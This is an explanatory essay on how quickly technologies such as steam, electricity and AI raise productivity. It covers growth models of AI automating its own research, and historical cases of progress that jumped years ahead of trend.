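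James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, Crafts (2004) estimated steam's later contribution to the growth of output per worker in Britain. His method, growth accounting, adds two effects, one of which comes from workers having more steam equipment. Between 1870 and 1910, for example, steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year and the owners of steam engines earned 2.2% of national income. Multiplying these figures gives 0.09 percentage points of growth a year.

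Steam power also became cheaper. In constant prices, one horsepower cost £7.90 a year in 1870 and £4.00 in 1910. For 9.7 million horsepower, the saving was about 1.8% of GDP, or 0.05 percentage points a year over forty years. Crafts made similar estimates for railways and steamships.

| Period | Engines | Railways | Steamships | Total, points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
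| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

Compounded, these rates imply that steam raised output per worker by about 1% in the seventy years to 1830 and by about 28% in the next eighty. The rate peaked roughly a century after Watt's patent.

Total steam horsepower grew by 5% to 6.5% a year throughout 1760 to 1870, with no sudden acceleration in 1830. But it started at only 5,000 and did not catch up with water power until 1830, when each supplied 165,000 horsepower. Because steam power started so small, its steady growth had almost no effect on the national figures for two generations.

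Early engines also burned too much coal. Engines before Watt's used about 30 pounds per horsepower each hour, and his used 12.5. High-pressure engines cut this to 5 pounds by the mid-19th century, but textile mills could not run them profitably until better boilers appeared in the 1840s. Fuel mattered even more at sea, where coal took up space that could have held cargo. In 1870 a steamship could make money only on voyages of up to about 3,500 miles. By the 1890s, steamships could profitably sail from Britain to the Far East.

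Crafts's totals leave out indirect benefits, such as the larger factories that smoother engines made possible. He thinks most of these came after 1850, so including them would make steam's effect bigger but no earlier. A stricter method assumes that investors would otherwise have put their money into something equally profitable, and so counts only the fall in costs. This reduces the totals after 1850 by about half.

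### The electric motor

*The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) uses the history of electricity to explain why computers had so far done little for productivity. In 1899, almost two decades after the first power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. That share reached half about twenty years later. By 1929, 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor, it was about 78% (Devine, 1983). These figures fit a logistic curve with a growth rate r of about 0.14 per year, which takes about 31 years to rise from 10% to 90%.

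A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned long shafts under the ceilings. Belts ran from the shafts down to the machines. Factory owners at first kept this layout when they adopted electricity, using one motor to turn the shaft for a group of machines. This saved some energy but didn't change the building or the order of work.

The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Factories no longer needed heavy shafts, so they could have lighter walls and spread out on a single floor. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, and one department could stop for changes without shutting down the rest. But a company usually had to build a new factory to get these benefits, and that made little sense while the old one still worked. Electricity from central power stations also remained expensive until about the First World War.

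David and Wright find that productivity in American manufacturing (output relative to both labour and capital) grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades and then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries, which suggests a common cause. Electricity was one candidate, and a change in the labour market was another. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and real industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier, which gave employers a strong reason to use labour better. David and Wright think electrification and the change in the labour market reinforced each other. Even in that decade, productivity in the private economy as a whole rose by only about 2% a year.

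Britain electrified later than the United States but faster, because it could copy methods that American companies had worked out. It built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the decade its factories were about as electrified as American ones. Productivity growth in British manufacturing also rose, but only to 1.9% a year, a smaller gain than in the United States. David and Wright suggest that this was because the United States had more experienced managers and more workers with a secondary education.

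### Whether the delays are getting shorter

An adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a particular country. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2008) estimated this lag for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They often had no record of a technology's first use in a country, so they inferred the date from how its use grew afterwards. In their model, use rises steeply just after arrival and then levels off towards a steady trend, so a curve that is still bending sharply indicates a recent arrival.

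The average lag was 47 years, with a standard deviation of 39, and lags had been getting shorter since the 19th century. Fink and colleagues extended the work to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones, and found an average lag of 41 years. The average fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. This fall may be somewhat exaggerated, since a technology invented in 2005 cannot yet have taken 50 years to arrive anywhere.

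Even after a technology reaches a country, its use still has to spread. In *If Technology has Arrived Everywhere, why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2014) found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they got new technologies but falling behind in how much they used them. According to Fink and colleagues, developing economies use a technology about half as intensively as advanced ones, though the gap shows signs of narrowing for technologies from after 2000.

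### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising a factory costs money before it brings any return. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson analysed how this affects measured productivity in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A company that retrains its staff or redesigns its procedures is investing, just as it is when it buys a machine. But official statistics count much of the cost and mostly leave out the intangible result, so the company seems to be using more labour for the same output.

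Suppose a company has 100 workers who each make one unit a day. For two years, ten of them stop making units and plan a new way of working. Measured productivity falls by 10%, to 0.9 units per worker. When the ten return to production, everyone makes 1.2 units a day. Measured productivity rises by a third, although the new method is only 20% better than the old one. On a graph, the dip followed by the rise looks like a J.

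Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that, after adjusting for intangible investment connected with computers, American productivity in 2017 was about 16% higher than the official figure. Their theory means that weak productivity figures are poor evidence for or against a new technology, because productivity dips when companies reorganise around a technology, whether or not it is useful, and only a useful one produces a later rise.

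### AI so far

AI has reached individuals very quickly. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, less than three years after its release. Companies have adopted AI more slowly. The Census Bureau regularly asks American businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Its original question covered only the production of goods and services, and the share answering yes rose from about 4% in autumn 2023 to about 10% two years later. The bureau then broadened the question to any business function, which immediately raised the share to about 18%. It rose to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). Most of the difference between 10% and 22% therefore comes from the change of wording.

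If the share follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, the rise from 18% to 22% implies an r of about 0.38. That is more than twice the rate for factory electrification, and half of all firms would be using AI in just under three and a half years. If the ceiling is 50%, adoption would start to slow in about six months. Two figures are not enough to determine the ceiling. The comparison with electrification is also inexact, because the figures for motors measure how much power they supplied, while a firm counts as an AI user even if it hardly uses AI.

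In software development, a large gain in one task can shrink before it reaches customers. In September 2026, MIT Sloan reported research by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, who found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. People still have to decide what to build, check that it works and persuade others to use it. A 30% rise in releases is still a large effect for a new tool, and it may grow if AI takes over more of the checking.

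### Whether AI must spread slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption and diffusion of those products. Better methods can appear in months, but people also have to change their habits, companies have to reorganise, and governments have to change their laws. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to limit the speed of AI's effects, however fast the methods improve. They think the limit is strictest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

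One reply is that AI is easier to distribute than engines or motors. It runs on computers and networks that most customers already have, and a company can give millions of them a better model overnight. This removes much of the delay that came from building power stations and replacing machinery. It does less to shorten the delay inside organisations, and the gap between ChatGPT's user numbers and the Census figures suggests that this delay is now the longer one.

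A stronger reply is that AI could do part of the reorganising itself. An AI system can write the software that connects it to a company's records, or draft new procedures, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory around it. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that sufficiently capable AI could join a company much as a remote employee does, so the company would need to change little. If he is right, adoption could speed up sharply once AI reached that level, and the slow adoption of weaker systems would be a poor guide to how quickly companies would adopt more capable ones.

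The results from software are some evidence against this reply, because AI should be able to remove obstacles most easily there. They mostly concern tools that help programmers, though, not systems that could replace a whole team. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strongest for work that depends on permission or trust. An AI system can prepare an application to a regulator in an hour, but the regulator still has to decide whether to approve it.

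### When the effects are sudden

An invention can have sudden effects if it is useful at once and few people need to adopt it. The United States tested the first nuclear weapon in July 1945 and used two in August. One government made the decision, and no other part of society had to reorganise. Effects on total output depend instead on what millions of people and firms do.

Suppose again that a technology eventually raises output by 50%, and that the gain is proportional to the share of firms using it, which follows a logistic curve. The largest gain in any one year would be 1.7% of the original output if the technology spread as fast as factory electrification, and just under 5% if it spread at the speed implied by the Census figures with a ceiling of 100%. To add 30% in a single year, it would have to spread from 10% of firms to 90% in about 19 months.

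To spread that fast, a technology would already have to be cheaper than what it replaced and work with existing buildings, equipment and rules. New companies could speed its spread by designing their work around it from the start, as the builders of new factories did in the 1920s. They would avoid the cost of converting an old business, but they would still need time to win customers from established firms.

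## Intelligence explosion: AI that speeds up AI research

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI doing the research that improves AI. The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for one in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

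The argument also depends on three conditions that Good did not state. First, AI research must be mainly intellectual work, although researchers also run experiments on expensive computers. Second, gains in ability must carry over to AI research, since a system that improves at chess or mathematics may be no better at designing AI. Third, if each improvement makes the next one harder, the added ability must be enough to overcome the extra difficulty. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if research runs short of something AI cannot supply.

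Writers often call this process recursive self-improvement, but disagree about what counts. According to a METR research note (2026), some people use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only for feedback strong enough to make growth super-exponential. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses it only for AI that can design and develop its own successor without human help, and adds, "We are not there yet." Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether there is *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI alone makes progress speed up while the number of people and chips stays the same.

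### The condition for software

AI could improve its own software much faster than companies could build new chip factories. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson therefore consider a software-only explosion, in which the amount of hardware stays fixed.

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it does with a given amount of computing power. Jones's equation from the growth models then becomes

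dA/dt = c L^λ A^(1−β)

where L is research labour and c is a constant. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computing power C, the labour available is C × A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Replacing L with CA gives

dA/dt = c C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

This is the power-law equation again, with an exponent of 1 + λ − β. If λ is greater than β, the exponent is above 1 and growth accelerates.

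As before, λ is below 1 when researchers duplicate one another's work, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If λ is 0.4, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 32%. If β is 0.32, the growth rate that a fixed number of researchers can achieve falls by 20% each time the software's efficiency doubles.

These are the default values for software in *GATE*, Epoch AI's model of automation. Each time efficiency doubles, the extra researchers raise the growth rate by 32% and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas lowers it by 20%, for a net increase of about 6%. As *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes, progress can speed up even while each improvement takes more work than the last.

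With λ = 0.392 and β = 0.476, estimates for a chess program, growth slows instead. The table compares the two cases, assuming the first doubling of efficiency takes three months.

| | λ = 0.4, β = 0.32 | λ = β | λ = 0.392, β = 0.476 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the one before | 5% shorter | the same | 6% longer |
| Time to improve a thousandfold | 24 months | 30 months | 40 months |
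| Time to improve a millionfold | 37 months | 60 months | 110 months |
| Length of the 20th doubling | 1.0 months | 3 months | 9.1 months |

In the first case, the curve goes to infinity after about four and a half years, but the cases differ much less over the first thousandfold improvement. The size of the initial speed-up may matter more. If replacing human researchers with AI made progress eight times as fast at the start, a thousandfold improvement would take three months in the accelerating case and five in the slowing one, and people would probably call either an explosion.

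Ord calls this process an efficiency explosion because A determines the number of AI researchers rather than their intelligence. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, since the researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### Estimates of the returns to software research

The ratio λ/β, known as the returns to research, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Growth accelerates if the ratio is above 1.

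*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimated the returns to research effort for Stockfish, an open-source chess program. It converted the improvement in the program's ratings from 2013 to 2024 into efficiency gains, and measured research effort by the number of test games that volunteers' computers completed each day. The estimated returns were 0.825 with a standard error of 0.15, just over one standard error below the threshold of 1.

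A simpler method, dividing the annual growth in Stockfish's efficiency (55%) by the annual growth in the number of tests (23%), gives a very different estimate of returns, about 2.4. But this method works only when both quantities have been growing steadily for a long time, and Stockfish improved suddenly in 2020 when its developers added a small neural network. Erdil and colleagues also warn that people may put more effort into a program when they expect it to improve, which would distort either estimate.

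When research effort and efficiency do grow steadily together, the data can be used to estimate the ratio λ/β, but they hardly constrain λ and β separately. In the American productivity data that Bloom and colleagues used, the two series are so closely correlated that 67 years of figures are worth about three independent observations. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that research effort had no effect.

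Eth and Davidson concluded that AI software has probably been improving faster than research effort has grown, which implies returns above 1. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) tried to adjust the returns for conditions after AI takes over the research. They started from Epoch AI's estimate of returns in computer vision, the field that teaches computers to interpret images.

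| Adjustment | Returns afterwards |
|---|---|
| None: efficiency of training for computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also yields more capable models | 2.8 |
| Companies also improve models after the main training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get ever larger computers to design for | 1.7 |
| Ideas run out faster as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

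Davidson and Houlden give the final figure a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and put the probability that progress would at first accelerate at about 60%. The final figure is close to the first only because large upward and downward adjustments nearly cancel out. Most of these adjustments are judgements, and leaving out any one of the last three would put the returns well above 1.2.

Davidson and Houlden's simulations give about a 60% chance that software improvements would bring more than three years of AI progress in under a year, and about a 20% chance that they would bring more than ten. A year of progress here means as much as better software and more computing power together have recently produced in a year. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers.

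### Whether experiments would hold research back

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs, while the rest went into experiments and other development work. If AI multiplied the number of researchers but the number of chips stayed the same, each researcher would have far less computing power.

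Davidson and Houlden's model allows for this by giving labour and computing power equal weight in research. Suppose AI replaces every researcher with 30 equally able ones who each think 30 times as fast. Labour rises 900-fold, but software progress becomes only about 15 times as fast. Equal weights also make acceleration harder, because λ/2 must now exceed β. The first case in the earlier table would no longer accelerate, since its λ/2 is 0.2 and its β is 0.32.

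Even this model assumes that enough labour can make up for any shortage of computing power. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power were 0.5, as it was between tasks in the earlier weak-link example, unlimited labour would only double research effort. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this elasticity from how AI companies responded as the relative cost of researchers and computing power changed. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

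Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so researchers could run more experiments on the same chips. Davidson and Houlden add that the most useful experiments are nearly as large as the leading models. Those models have grown along with the supply of chips, so companies have not been able to run many more such experiments each year, yet software has kept improving. This is a good reason not to assume that progress would stop if the supply of chips were fixed, but it does not show that hundreds of times as many researchers could use those chips well.

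Some algorithms may also work only on large computers. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that improvements in the main stage of training multiplied efficiency by about 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme formula, capability = T × min(A, T), where T is the computing power used for training and A is algorithmic efficiency. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A further to 1,000 has no effect unless T also increases.

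They also offer a more hopeful explanation. Companies have had more computing power every year, so researchers had good reason to look for algorithms that suited larger computers. If the supply were fixed, they might look for other kinds of algorithms and find them. We can't tell from past data which explanation is right, because computing power grew throughout. Companies could test this directly by randomly giving some teams more researchers and others more computing power. It would be cheaper to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both.

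### How strong the feedback was in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated whether current AI meets the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They estimate that software must become about 15% more efficient to raise the score by one point. Software efficiency has tripled each year while research effort has also roughly tripled, so a 15% gain in efficiency takes about 15% more effort. Progress can therefore sustain its own acceleration if each new point makes research at least 15% more productive.

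They compared two of Anthropic's models to estimate how much each point had helped. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. In a survey for Claude Mythos Preview, another of the company's models, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded, which is well below the threshold. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

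The fourfold figure is probably too high. Workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Research also speeds up by less than staff productivity does, because labour is only one part of research. Both points strengthen the conclusion that the feedback was too weak over the period as a whole.

However, an average doesn't show whether the return on each point has risen recently. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each of those points would have added 19%. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been increasing.

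The threshold is uncertain too. They cite one estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year, rather than threefold, when every stage of development is counted. With their other figures unchanged, this would lower the threshold to about 7%, and a gain of 9% would pass it. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, each unit of effort achieves less than the calculation assumes, and the threshold is higher.

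Revenue could also strengthen the feedback, since more capable AI earns more money for companies to spend on chips and data. On the central estimate, the software loop has about 60% of the strength it needs, and these economic loops could in principle supply the rest. Cunningham and colleagues expect them to be slower than the software loop. In *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, Cole (2026) reports that Anton Korinek, an economist who leads research on transformative AI at Anthropic, thinks fully automating AI research could produce a growth explosion in as little as three years. Korinek acknowledges that AI's effects are not yet visible in national economic statistics.

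Nathan Lambert instead expects friction to grow as companies add AI agents, with more work lost or repeated. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential. Repeated work means a low λ, but a low λ alone would not make software efficiency grow linearly. If λ were 0.4, linear growth would require a β of 1.4, several times the estimates above. His prediction is more plausible for a score such as the Epoch index, because steady exponential gains in efficiency produce roughly linear gains in points.

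### What AI contributes to AI research

Anthropic reports that it is delegating a growing share of its AI development to AI systems, and that this is speeding up its work. The speed-up can be much smaller than one might expect from that share. Suppose researchers must complete their tasks one after another, and AI finishes a quarter of the work instantly. The project would be only a third faster, because people would still need just as long for the rest. To double the pace this way, AI would have to do half the work instantly. AI could help more by trying ideas that nobody would otherwise have had time for, but its share of the work does not measure the value of those ideas.

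Cunningham and colleagues report from Anthropic's data that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. More code does not necessarily mean better models. Elsewhere, increased coding activity led to a much smaller rise in finished software. In a more relevant test, of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview made better choices than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the models of 2025.

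AI does best on research problems where it can easily check the result. It beats people given 8 to 40 hours to optimise a program, but often fails at complex debugging. Further progress on the easy parts soon helps less. For example, if two steps of training cost the same and AI makes one of them free, the total cost falls only by half. AI could also become much better at improving algorithms without improving much at most other jobs, so an explosion in software might have little effect on the economy at first.

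Forecasts about full automation are easy to confuse with forecasts about acceleration. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. In a METR study from August 2025, AI experts gave a median 20% chance, and superforecasters 8%, that the growth rate of effective computing power (a measure that combines chips and better software) would triple by 2029. Even if a system could build its own successor, progress might not accelerate, because its speed would still depend on the returns to research and the supply of computing power.

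### Software and factories compared

The software loop repeats faster than robot factories could copy themselves. Training a new model takes months, while the factories would take about a year to replicate using existing methods.

Software also seems to have more room to grow. Davidson and Houlden estimate that it could become between a million and ten million billion times as efficient after AI takes over the research, or 20 to 53 doublings. They first guess that training such an AI would take 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime of learning, then add gains that might go beyond human learning, such as better and more plentiful data. By comparison, the sunlight that reaches Earth carries roughly 10,000 times as much power as people now use, so solar-powered factories confined to Earth could double their energy use only about 13 times from today's level.

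Even so, software would probably reach its limits first because it could double much faster. With a doubling time of three months, 20 doublings would take five years, and an eightfold speed-up would cut that to less than eight months. If factories doubled once a year, 13 doublings would take 13 years. Once software stopped improving, further growth in AI's capacity would depend on making more chips, which would depend on how fast factories could expand.

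## Discontinuity: progress that arrives years ahead of trend

A discontinuity is a single advance that arrives many years earlier than expected from the previous trend. It differs from AI that improves AI, which would speed up progress over many successive steps. In its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the research group AI Impacts searched the history of technology to find out how common discontinuities were, partly to inform the debate over whether AI's takeoff would be continuous.

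The group measures a discontinuity by how many years ahead of trend the advance came. A moderate discontinuity is 10 to 100 years ahead, and a large one is at least 100 years ahead. A discontinuity also counts as robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly falls outside it.

### Measuring a jump in years

The record temperature for superconductors shows how the calculation works. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. Physicists discovered the effect in 1911 in mercury, which superconducts below about 4.2 kelvin (4.2 degrees above absolute zero). By 1986 they had a material that worked at 35 kelvin, and in 1987 a ceramic called YBCO raised the record to 93 kelvin.

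The metric is the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers usually modeled the past trend as either a straight line or an exponential, whichever they judged to fit better. They chose a straight line for superconductors. The record had risen by about 31 kelvin in 75 years, or 0.41 kelvin a year.

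At that rate, another 58 kelvin would have taken 141 years, so the trend predicted 93 kelvin for about 2127. YBCO arrived in 1987, which was 140 years early. For a straight-line trend, the size of a jump in years is

(new value − last value) / past gain per year − years since the last value

Because of the subtraction at the end, a century without progress followed by a sudden return to the old trend does not count as a discontinuity.

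If the trend is assumed to be exponential, YBCO was 33 years early, a moderate discontinuity instead of a large one. The record had grown by an average of 2.9% a year, and at that rate it would have reached 93 kelvin in about 2020.

### What the investigation found

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) summarised results for 37 trends. Ten events caused large robust discontinuities, and five caused moderate robust ones. Another 48 events were at least ten years ahead of the best-guess trend, but the earlier data were too sparse or uneven to make this clearly surprising.

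The table lists the ten large ones. The last column, calculated from the same data, assumes exponential growth in every case.

| Event | What jumped | Years early, as reported | Years early, exponential trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BCE | Height of structures | about 8,500 | about 8,500 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | about 2,100 | about 200 |
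| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | about 1,300 | 12 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 | about 60 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | about 100 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | 132 | 54 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 | 28 |
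| YBCO, 1987 | Superconducting temperature | 140 | 33 |

Other versions of the results give different totals, mostly because they count different things. Grace's ten, five and 48 events add up to 63, as do the ten large robust events and 53 smaller or less robust ones on the investigation's main page. That page also counts 88 discontinuities, because one event can break several trends. The Pyramid of Djoser, for example, counts as three discontinuities because it set records in three slightly different measures of height. The ten large events produced 14 large robust discontinuities.

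The number of trends is 37 at the start of Grace's article but 38 in its summary and on the main page. Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one discontinuity of some kind. Another published tally has 68 discontinuities in 17 trends, so it probably covers fewer cases.

### Bombs, ocean crossings and bright lights

Weight for weight, chemical explosives took about a thousand years to improve from half as powerful as TNT to about twice as powerful. The bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* reports that the bomb came more than 3,000 years ahead of trend, even with other reasonable choices of trend. The jump was so large mainly because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones.

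The early nuclear bombs were not clearly cheaper than TNT for the same explosive power. In 2014 dollars, making one more bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, while a ton of TNT cost around $10,400. The comparison is rough because the TNT price excludes the other parts of a conventional bomb. But it shows that a technology can jump thousands of years ahead of trend in one metric while making little or no progress in another.

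The speed record for crossing the Atlantic jumped for a different reason. Ocean liners had become gradually faster for about eighty years, as shipping companies competed for a speed title called the Blue Riband. Aircraft improved much more quickly, but at first they could fly only a few hundred feet. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew non-stop from Newfoundland to Ireland in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Aircraft had been improving for sixteen years by then, but this progress didn't affect the record until they had enough range to cross the ocean.

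Missiles followed the same pattern. A ballistic missile flies most of its course without power, so it can cross even the narrowest part of the Atlantic only if it travels at about 7,000 knots. Any missile with enough range was therefore bound to be much faster than the aircraft of the 1950s. Grace points out that people who followed the speed of rockets could have predicted this jump. The case for a sudden arrival of nanofactories also relies on a threshold, but in error rate rather than range.

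Argon flashes, made by setting off explosives in argon gas, appeared in 1943 and were about 45 times as intense as any earlier artificial light. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in light intensity* puts them roughly 1,000 years ahead of trend. Grace does not consider the jump robust, because the data contain only a few older measurements, spread over more than two thousand years.

Penicillin produced no such jump. Doctors first treated a patient with it in 1941, and American companies were mass-producing it by 1944. Deaths from syphilis in the United States fell steeply around then, but AI Impacts found no year in which the decline was ten years ahead of trend. The fastest fall began slightly before penicillin could have been in wide use. An earlier drug worked about as well when patients took it, although the treatment was so unpleasant that penicillin was still a great improvement. Many patients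 also had to receive penicillin before national figures could change, so its slow spread would have smoothed out a sudden advance in medicine.

### What the large jumps had in common

Discontinuities were most common in useful product features, such as the size of a ship, that are not the main purpose of the work. Trends in such features averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. The six trends that measured how well a product did its main job had no large discontinuities.

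One possible explanation is that people work hardest on what they care about most. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that this work produces many small improvements, which keep progress smooth. The speed record for crossing the Atlantic fits this idea. It rose in small steps while liners competed for the Blue Riband, and in larger steps once aircraft held the record and few people were trying to break it. This is weak evidence, because aircraft differed from liners in many other ways.

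New science contributed to some of the jumps. Physicists had only recently discovered nuclear fission when governments began to build nuclear bombs. The accepted theory of superconductors seemed to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, until researchers tried ceramics instead of metal alloys. But Grace is unsure whether new science makes jumps more likely, or whether breakthroughs are common enough that a few would coincide with jumps anyway. A list she glanced at suggests there were about 70 comparable advances in basic science during the 20th century, though she thinks probably far fewer of them immediately gave people a new capability.

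An invention's fame is a poor guide to whether it caused a jump. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, a machine that removes seeds from cotton, is one of the best-known inventions in American history, but it was only 10 to 25 years ahead of a very uncertain trend. American cotton production grew about as fast before it as after.

### Jumps and trend breaks

A jump raises the level of a quantity, while a trend break changes how fast the quantity grows. The two can occur together or separately, as the history of bridges shows.

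A bridge's span is the distance between two neighbouring supports. The George Washington Bridge in New York opened in 1931 with a span of 3,500 feet, which the American Society of Civil Engineers' page *George Washington Bridge* describes as virtually double the previous record. The record had grown by an average of about 12 feet a year since 1826, so the bridge was 132 years ahead of the trend. San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge raised the record to 4,200 feet in 1937. The record stayed far above the old trend, but over the next 44 years it grew by only about 10 feet a year, slightly more slowly than before 1931.

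AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length* calculates that the record bridge span grew by 0.25 feet a year before 1826 and by 35 feet a year afterwards. The later growth came in uneven bursts, so there was no clear turning point.

| Case | Jump | Growth before | Growth after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge spans, 1930s | 132 years | 12 feet a year | 10 feet a year |
| Superconductors, 1987 | 140 years | 0.41 kelvin a year | 5.7 kelvin a year |
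| Land speed records, first jet vehicles | Under 10 years | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year |
| Light intensity, 1943 | About 1,000 years, not robust | 0.4% a year | 90% or 190% a year |

Land speed records show a break without a jump. With jet-propelled cars, the pace of progress rose about ninetyfold, but the records came so close together that none was ten years ahead of the long-run trend. The figures for light show both a jump and a break, although the size of the break is uncertain. Grace gives the later growth as 90% a year, while the case study gives 190%. Compounded over the 65 years of data, these rates would produce results that differ by a factor of about a trillion.

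The growth rate changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of these at least one change coincided with a discontinuity. If this pattern holds generally, a discontinuity may be followed by further fast progress, though Grace says the observation was a quick one that needs checking. The pyramids are an exception over the long run. The record height rose from 13 metres to 146.5 metres within about a century of Djoser's pyramid, and then nobody built anything taller for almost four thousand years.

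A trend break takes longer to confirm than a jump, which is visible as soon as it happens. The researchers generally waited for two surprising advances in a row before treating progress as following a new, faster trend.

### How far to trust the counts

The researchers collected about ninety suggestions, many from people who had answered questions online or hoped to win a reward for finding a discontinuity. They also searched for pictures of abrupt graphs. Because they looked for jumps rather than taking a random sample of trends, AI Impacts treats its results as a loose upper limit on how common jumps are in similar trends.

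The size of a discontinuity also depends on the metric. The first Atlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to send a message of 98 words, while ships took over a week. A ship would still have been faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words. The cable therefore represents a jump of two thousand years on a metric based on short messages, but might show no jump on one based on long messages. The researchers tried to choose natural metrics and left out those that nobody cares about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square. This prevents the worst abuses but leaves many reasonable metrics.

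The choice of trend model can change the size of a jump even more. If all the trends are treated as exponential, only five of the ten large discontinuities still clearly represent a century of progress or come close, and the transatlantic flight is almost exactly at 100 years. The second telegraph cable's jump falls from about 1,300 years to 12, because an exponential curve that includes the first cable's leap already predicts very rapid progress. Other trends are neither linear nor exponential. The size of British warships grew along something like a hyperbola, with an asymptote in the late 1860s, and against that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early instead of about 400. Ship size did not keep following that curve, and by many measures shipbuilders took forty years to build a larger ship.

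Measuring jumps in years also makes them look bigger where progress was slow. The Washington Monument of 1884 was only about 6% taller than the previous record, but this put it more than 100 years ahead of a trend that went back to prehistory. The supersonic airliner Concorde more than doubled the record speed across the Atlantic in 1973 but was only 19 years ahead of trend, because aircraft had been improving quickly.

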